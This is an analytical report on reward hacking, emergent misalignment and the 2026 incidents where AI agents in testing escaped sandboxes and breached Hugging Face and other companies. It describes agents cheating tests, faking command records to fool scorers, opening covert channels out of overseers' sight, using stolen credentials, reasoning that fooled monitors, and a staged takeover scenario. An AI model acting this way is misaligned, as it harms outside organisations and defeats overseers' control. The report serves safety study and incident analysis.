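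One correction, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model's misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because cheating with permission does not imply a bad character. But the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, so this fix is incomplete on its own.

This kind of neglect can raise two of the factors in the three-factor breakdown. A misaligned model is more likely to take a dangerous action, and if it also sabotages monitoring software, the safeguards are more likely to fail. If both chances double, the chance of losing control quadruples.

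### Whether other researchers got the same result

Anthropic ran the experiment on its own model with its own training tasks, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly. Two teams built similar experiments with openly available models.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They made two versions of the training tasks, one that the model could cheat on and one in which they had patched every known weakness, which allows a small-scale comparison of neglect and care.

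Each trained model received a score from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in awkward situations and judges its behaviour. The other two were staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a new monitor. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. Models trained on the patched tasks scored lower, as did models that had cheated with permission.

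Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. A company that checked only what the model said about cheating would have wrongly concluded that the precaution had worked.

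Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got weaker results at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, reinforcement learning taught all four to cheat anyway. When the models knew about the cheats only from documents, just the Olmo models learned to use them, with these results:

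| Model | Average misalignment across six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the scenario behind the last column, the model is a trading assistant at a financial firm that will expand its AI trading program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model has the chance to invent a violation. This one test accounts for most of the increase in the average.

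Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo model, because its comparison model had also become slightly misaligned. For the larger GPT-OSS model, cheating made little difference to misalignment in one version of the experiment, and misalignment fell in another. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, unlike in the other two studies.

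Uncorrected cheating can make a model broadly misaligned, but does not always, and nobody yet knows which models are most at risk. Anthropic describes tests like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". The models may also have detected that they were being tested in some cases. In a small check, Golechha and colleagues found that a misaligned model's behaviour improved more when its instructions mentioned being tested than when it was asked to act aligned.

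### Whether companies can prevent the cheating

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, describes a similar problem in the training of a frontier model. Some training tasks rewarded the model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, often when the tools it needed were missing or broken. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that such probing had become more common during one of the training runs. There was no second run with the tasks repaired, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it shows that the problem also occurs in tasks that researchers did not make exploitable on purpose.

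Developers can avoid some of this. The Chinese company Xiaomi noticed early on that its model MiMo-V2.6 tended to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company built a separate agent to look for weaknesses in the training tasks. The company fixed what the agent found and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat on any task. A stronger model may find more weaknesses, but the work is feasible, so a company that skips it altogether is neglecting a known precaution.

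OpenAI points out that the size of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. That is a poor defence of a weakness that a reviewer had already reported, though it would be a fair one if nobody had noticed the weakness.

### Changing the instructions and software around a model

A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Every deployed model runs inside other software that gives it tools and passes on its output. It also starts with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. In the evaluations that led to the 2026 incident, OpenAI's models had only light, generic instructions.

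After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. It ran the test with those light instructions and again with the software and system prompt that its customers use, which encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In experiments it called preliminary, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise such systems can fall more than 100-fold with the customer setup.

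This is a very large effect for such an easy step, but the result is hard to assess. OpenAI gives the ratio but not the two rates. If the original rate was 20%, a hundredfold drop would leave 1 failure in 500 runs, and by the rule of three, confirming that would take about 1,500 runs without a failure. If the original rate was 1%, the drop would leave 1 in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear which change mattered. It describes the production software as the software behind ChatGPT in one passage and behind Codex, its coding tool, in another. It also writes only that the rate "can drop" this much and does not say how typical the result is.

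OpenAI left out its usual protections to measure the most that the models could do, not because it forgot them or wanted to save time. But a company that removes one layer of protection relies more heavily on the others, in this case the sandbox, and has more reason to test them first.

Instructions are also an unreliable safeguard if training has rewarded the model for ignoring them. Golechha and colleagues told their models not to cheat, and the models learned to cheat anyway. A second safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions is therefore valuable. OpenAI has a separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

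### Cheating that spreads among agents

In these experiments, models worked alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when one member of a team cheats. Vaid, a Harvard Business School researcher with no model of his own to defend, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models.

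Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

Vaid then gave agents a file showing the code their teammates had submitted. When the file contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The faulty test acts as a common cause of cheating, because accepting one cheat can change the behaviour of the whole team.

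An obvious precaution is to catch the cheat and reject it. This helped less than one might expect. The following results all come from the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw in the shared file | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that was accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that was accepted | 96% |

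The rows come from separate experiments with somewhat different instructions, so only the last two are directly comparable. In those, about two-thirds of the agents copied the cheating agent despite the audit notice that it had been penalised. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions cheated anyway.

Other agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test, which honest work could not pass. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might be a better precaution, but Vaid did not test this. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests as well as visible ones.

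Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

Even a single misleading sentence could lead agents to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although their instructions still prohibited it. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, because the agents learned from what the system approved, even when it contradicted their instructions.

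The habit of cheating did not always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore be a simple way to contain cheating.

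One model, Claude Opus 5.5, completely resisted copying cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it is too early to rank the companies. About four-fifths of the agents in the experiments ran on one model, and every task was a programming problem with a bad test. Cheating on such a problem is also very different from losing control of an AI system, although the agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident were also looking for answers to a test.

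### Scoring 13 models

Each of these experiments measures one or two kinds of behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine many of them into one score. They argue that a model becomes dangerous when three things coincide, as with human crime:

- M, misaligned motive, covers tendencies such as seeking power, protecting itself and telling users what they want to hear.
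- C, harmful capability, covers skills such as hacking, working for long periods without help and knowledge relevant to weapons.
- E, evasion of monitoring, covers deception, sabotage and awareness of being watched.

They measured 13 such traits with 29 tests, each scored from 0 to 1. The average of the traits in each group gives M, C and E, and the overall score is

LoC = M × C × E

A model that scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, would have an overall score of 0.12. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a model that cannot evade monitoring scores zero overall, however capable it is otherwise. The formula looks like the three-factor breakdown of loss of control, but its factors are test scores and not probabilities, so a score of 0.12 does not mean a 12% chance of losing control.

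The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. To test whether the scores predicted failures, Huang and colleagues ran each model through 400 simulated cases, including ones in which an agent could shut down a competing program or trick another agent into sharing its access. They counted a failure only if the model took a harmful action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, missed it.

Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is greater because five of the models belong to the same Qwen family. For individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score is better for comparing models than for predicting what a model will do in a particular situation.

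The simulations also strongly pushed the models toward harmful behavior. One instructed the agent to keep a secret copy of malicious software. Failing that test shows that a model will carry out a harmful instruction and conceal it, which is worrying, but not that it would do so on its own initiative. The tests used to calculate the score measure some of the same tendencies as the simulations, so part of the correlation is unsurprising.

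### Why capability does not explain the differences

Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2, although the two models had similar capabilities. The main reason was that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to evade monitoring. This suggests that dangerous behaviour depends on more than capability, so safety work may matter as well as the decision to build a stronger model.

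Most of the models could tell when they were being monitored, with an average awareness score of 0.71. They were much less likely to act on that awareness, averaging 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for hiding their abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more aware models but seldom acted against the monitor. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in alignment training may explain this. That is plausible, but the companies' models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not assign the training at random.

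Switching on extended reasoning in three Qwen models generally improved their abilities, but it also raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%. A company that adds such reasoning without repeating its safety tests could therefore be relying on results that no longer apply.

### How much the added safety steps helped

Huang and colleagues then tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, safer. They trained it against its misaligned motives, and separately told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from it. They measured the effect on failures in the simulations, not on the overall score:

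| Safety step | Average failure rate | Average score on general ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 32% | 86.2 |
| Training against the worst motive | 28% | 85.2 |
| Training against the motives that scored above 0.3 | 25% | 85.7 |
| Training against all five motives | 25% | 83.5 |
| Better-informed monitor | 30% | Not applicable |
| Better-informed monitor and training against the motives above 0.3 | 22% | Not reported |

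The best combination removed about a third of the failures. Training against every motive made the model no safer than concentrating on the motives the tests had identified, and it reduced the model's general ability more. This gives companies a practical reason to run those tests first.

The better-informed monitor had a mixed effect. Failures fell from 48% to 37% in simulations of harmful competition and from 22% to 17% in those where agents cooperated to get round restrictions. These two drops alone would have lowered the average to 28%, but it fell only to 30%, so failures must have increased in the other two groups. A monitor that focuses on the expected kinds of evasion may check less carefully for other kinds.

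Even with both steps, the model did something harmful without being detected in more than a fifth of the cases. These cases were deliberately difficult, and a stronger monitor than GPT-4.1 would probably have caught more of them. Tests can also understate the danger. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

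## The AI containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. OpenAI has described its decisions in enough detail for outsiders to assess, at each point, whether a different choice would have prevented the breach.

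### How the tests worked

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

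The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to the same internal server, which stored software packages. At first they also shared a login. Agents found that they could leave messages for each other on the server and reach the internet through it. The server was a common cause of failure, because its weaknesses defeated both kinds of isolation.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

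### May: the first messages

OpenAI traces the trouble to ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which its sandbox blocked. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to break into the package server to get online. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the server asking whether anyone had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. The messages continued in June.

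OpenAI could have shut down the message board and the internet route as soon as the team saw them. Fixing that flaw would not have blocked the agents in July, because they used a different one, but it might have made them less likely to look for flaws.

The research model was in training while the board was open, and its training rewarded some of its cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed fairly steady, but the rate of serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

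Closing the channel in May would have given the model less practice, though nobody can say how much difference this would have made. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes their habit of improvising other channels grew out of that training. Agents could also leave messages in places other than the package server. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such cases, describes a separate investigation that found OpenAI agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, beginning with test edits on 11 May.

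### 27 June: the evaluation continues

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

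It continued for another week. The agents installed their own programs on the server, and on 4 July their traffic knocked it offline.

If the staff had stopped the run on 27 June, they would almost certainly have prevented the outage and a week of deeper intrusion. Stopping it would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from new runs that started on 7 July. The main benefit would have been that OpenAI had ten days to investigate before those runs started, instead of two. It might still have missed the flaw that agents used in July, which even the server software's developer, JFrog, did not know about. But with more time, someone might have asked whether agents in a hacking test should have access to a shared server.

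The staff investigated the alert and correctly identified its source, but misjudged what it meant. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and probe, so the activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Without a count of that month's false alarms, it is hard to judge how obvious the warning was.

### 5 to 7 July: repair and restart

While investigating the outage on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and programs that could run commands on the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July.

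The repair failed within hours of the restart. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The first agents in the investigation's data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached a public website six minutes after midnight. By the next evening, the agents had a new message board made out of folder names.

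One team saw the messages in May and responders saw them again in June, but at the beginning of July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or that it mattered. They treated the incident as a server fault and repaired the server, when the agents had been looking for ways around their restrictions for two months. Similarly, before the 2025 collision at Washington's airport, several groups each held part of the evidence and nobody put it together.

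The decision to restart the evaluations had the clearest effect. If OpenAI had kept them stopped, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would never have started, and the breach of 11 to 13 July would not have happened. A longer pause alone might only have delayed the breach, since the same agents on the same server would probably have found the same flaw a week or two later.

Changing the test environment would have been a feasible and more lasting solution. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the breach, OpenAI blocked their access to the package server, cut off outbound traffic and required stronger sandboxes. Doing this two weeks earlier would have hampered research that needs software packages or web pages, but OpenAI could have started by restricting only the hacking tests. The restrictions might not have been foolproof, since two agents had taken over the machine that hosted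 their sandbox. Even so, an agent with no route out of that machine would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face.

When OpenAI restarted the evaluation two days after the discovery of a serious compromise, it could also have done so in stages, beginning with a smaller trial, at little cost. The real rate is unknown, but if one agent in 200 would start probing the server without encouragement from others, a trial with 1,000 agents would have had a 99.3% chance of including at least one such agent. Somebody would still have had to read the transcripts.

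### 8 to 20 July: nobody notices

From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

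On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. On 20 July, twelve days after the agents first got online, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had used them mostly on coding agents that its staff worked with, and much less on research tests. OpenAI says the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The review model that OpenAI later tried on records of the incident would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

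These results suggest that better monitoring would have helped, but the tests were favourable because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the same monitors raise false alarms. An alert also does nothing if the run continues, as it did on 27 June. Teams at OpenAI that receive a severe alert are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule would have stopped the evaluation in June, because the alert was genuine.

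The delay also affected OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found secret keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used the keys to regain administrator access and then took control of a wider group of internal machines. OpenAI had not yet linked its agents to the breach that Hugging Face announced on 16 July. If it had made the link that day, it could have shut down the evaluation three days before the agents took over these machines.

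OpenAI had at least four opportunities to prevent the breach: in May, on 27 June, at the restart and in the three days after agents got online. Each time, its staff failed to recognise the agents' behaviour as a danger in itself. A mistake like that can undo several safeguards at once, so the four opportunities were not independent. If they had been, and each had had an even chance of success, the probability of missing all four would have been 1 in 16.

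### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

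The figures for scale are fairly reliable. The investigators tested how complete their data were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the data captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

The study could not cover most of the decisions described above. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May activity and the events of 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The account of who saw which warning and what they did about it therefore comes only from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent embarrassing details, so the mistakes it admits are probably real, but it may have left others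 out.

The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors and that they cannot rule out that it deliberately deceived them. They also acknowledge that they wanted companies to remain willing to invite investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

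Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI says that the agents were cheating by searching online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already generate the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their effort on fooling this scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

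OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

The outside account is more convincing, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have removed the temptation by storing them more securely. But agents that want to deceive a scorer have a reason to interfere with whatever is checking them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small trials. The agents' written reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer, and neither investigation found much sign of attempts to deceive people.

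The agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot judge whether clearer wording would have helped.

Impossible tasks gave the agents much of their motive. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have left out the most doubtful ones or given agents an approved way to report that a task could not be done. Leaving out every unsolved task would have made the test less informative,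 because the hardest tasks reveal the most about a stronger model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the findings from 141,006 test runs. Claude had received a made-up scenario and a message that it had no internet access. Some of the machines were online, however, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

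- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In four separate runs it broke in, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
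- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed 10,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six. Only a search of the whole collection was likely to find them. That search took about a day, yet the earliest of the six runs dated from April. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. A tester could try opening an outside website from inside the sandbox in a few seconds.

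The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Models in the same family can share blind spots, so Claude's review of Claude's behaviour is weaker evidence than a review by independent investigators. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation, with broader access than METR had at OpenAI.

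### A changed explanation

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model.) Claude had believed that everything it could reach was part of a simulation, a belief Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew much of that defence. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and were reckless about the possible harm.

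This change came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly attacked anyway, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

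The research model had been the most reassuring of the three in July because it stopped by itself. But when the researchers reran its transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the real company may have been lucky that it stopped. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is uncertain evidence of progress because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar uncertainty about a separate incident with Mythos 5, where the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree on whether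 newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's plan to rely more on reading its models' reasoning.

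### One contractor, four companies

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular said it was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester questioned the design of the sandbox and how Meta decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test.

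Google confirmed in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. According to the newspaper's report, which Willison quotes, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google had known about the incidents since July but did not think they warranted public disclosure, because the model had caused no harm.

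OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. The same contractor's setup problems therefore affected tests for four of the leading AI companies. These cases suggest that none of the four had adequately checked an outside supplier's work. They are weaker evidence of how often sandboxes fail, because they had a common cause and so are not independent.

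The UK AI Security Institute's incident had a different cause. In July, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access with the developers' hacking filters off. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised action online. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

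### Security failure or misalignment

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. This argument is strong for Irregular's tests. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, likewise emphasises that the cause was a misconfiguration, not a model deciding to break out. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended.

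How far each incident went depended on the model's behaviour as well as its internet access. In Irregular's tests, Gemini stopped once it recognised a real company, though it had already broken in, while Opus 4.7 carried on. These were different tests, and the companies' accounts are selective, so the results do not support a fair ranking of the models.

The three-factor breakdown of loss of control includes both explanations. The model contributes the dangerous action, the failed sandbox is the security failure, and a breach requires both. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models cut the rate of harmful actions from about 80% to 30%, which removes roughly three-fifths of the risk if nothing else changes. Taking the test machines offline would have removed nearly all of it at much lower cost, because the Claude models were not trying to escape.

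OpenAI's agents were trying to escape, which makes the two factors harder to separate. A persistent agent is more likely to do something dangerous and also more likely to find the flaw in its sandbox, so its training affects whether the containment holds. Both readings are therefore right about OpenAI. It had given thousands of hackers a shared server and login, against basic security practice, and had trained a model that kept looking for a way out until it found one.

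### Accidents during safety testing

Nearly all these incidents happened while companies were testing how dangerous their models were. A company that skipped these tests would have avoided them, but would have released its models without knowing what they could do. This is the opposite of what the simplest version of the neglect argument predicts, and another reason not to rank companies by the number of incidents they report.

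Turning off the hacking filters for these tests was not neglect, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. But the companies then relied on test environments and treated them as less dangerous than they were. Anthropic now says such environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

Safety testing does not explain all of the failures, since OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, on tasks such as finding a missing data file. Willison can see how a company training thousands of agents at once might overlook a few that leave each other messages. That is a fair excuse for not noticing them at first, but it does not apply to the period after an internal team had seen them, or to the administrator-level compromise that responders found in July.

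The incidents are also a poor guide to what customers face. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their product safeguards would have caught most of this behaviour, and the customer software and instructions greatly reduced it in OpenAI's later experiments.

### Whether control was lost

From 8 July until 20 July, OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents, and it did not stop them in time to protect another company, Hugging Face. This was a temporary loss of control under the definition used here, if the breach counts as serious harm. It probably does, given the private data and the level of access involved, though the damage was limited. The incident would be a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale by Stix and colleagues, unless the total cost turns out to exceed $1.4 billion. It does not meet the standard of the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI regained control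 without extreme difficulty.

OpenAI could arguably have shut the agents down at any time. When staff finally acted, they quickly ended the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But being able to shut agents down doesn't help if staff don't know in time that they need to. Earlier detection and a willingness to stop the test would have been enough to stop these agents.

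Anthropic's cases are closer to the borderline. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, nobody was supervising them closely enough to intervene, and the company learned of the break-ins weeks or months later. But the harm was smaller, and each run involved a single agent that kept to its assigned exercise. Google's incidents look more like near misses because the model withdrew by itself, though it had still intruded into three companies' systems. Too little is public about Meta's incidents to judge them.

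OpenAI's incident could have been worse. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but nobody seems to have intended it as a response to the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared the July incident with the reward hacking known about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from that behavior to a full AI takeover. The agents had worked in large groups, some had risked failing their own tasks to help the rest, and projects had continued after individual agents ended. Jackson and Ford quote Cotra's warning that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous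 territory."

In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents could begin by setting up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and disabling the systems that might find it. The company would keep supplying computing power and training stronger models, which the hidden agents could recruit. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents could gradually gain control of the company and of the next generation of AI. In late August, Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. This forecast concerns the agents' capabilities and does not mean that Cotra expects a takeover by then.

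"More than halfway" is a personal impression, with no scale to measure it. The later steps could be much harder than the earlier ones. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they planned anything beyond that. An agent with that aim has no obvious reason to take over a company.

However, parts of the first step have already happened. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access with keys that others had left behind, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server once to remove them. They made little effort to hide from people. Staff and investigators could reconstruct the incident largely because the agents had recorded what they were doing in thousands of messages and in their own reasoning.

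## What AI companies' records show about safety work

The 2026 incidents are evidence that AI companies sometimes neglect safety work, but they don't show how often or why. The companies' own documents are the best source on both, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing admission, though it can leave others out. Employees know about decisions that no document describes, but those who talk to journalists tend to be the worried ones and are usually anonymous. Outside raters apply one standard to every company, but they rely largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

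### Testing periods

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models for dangerous abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the time fell from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". Both articles retell the *Financial Times* report, which rests on testimony, so they count as one source.

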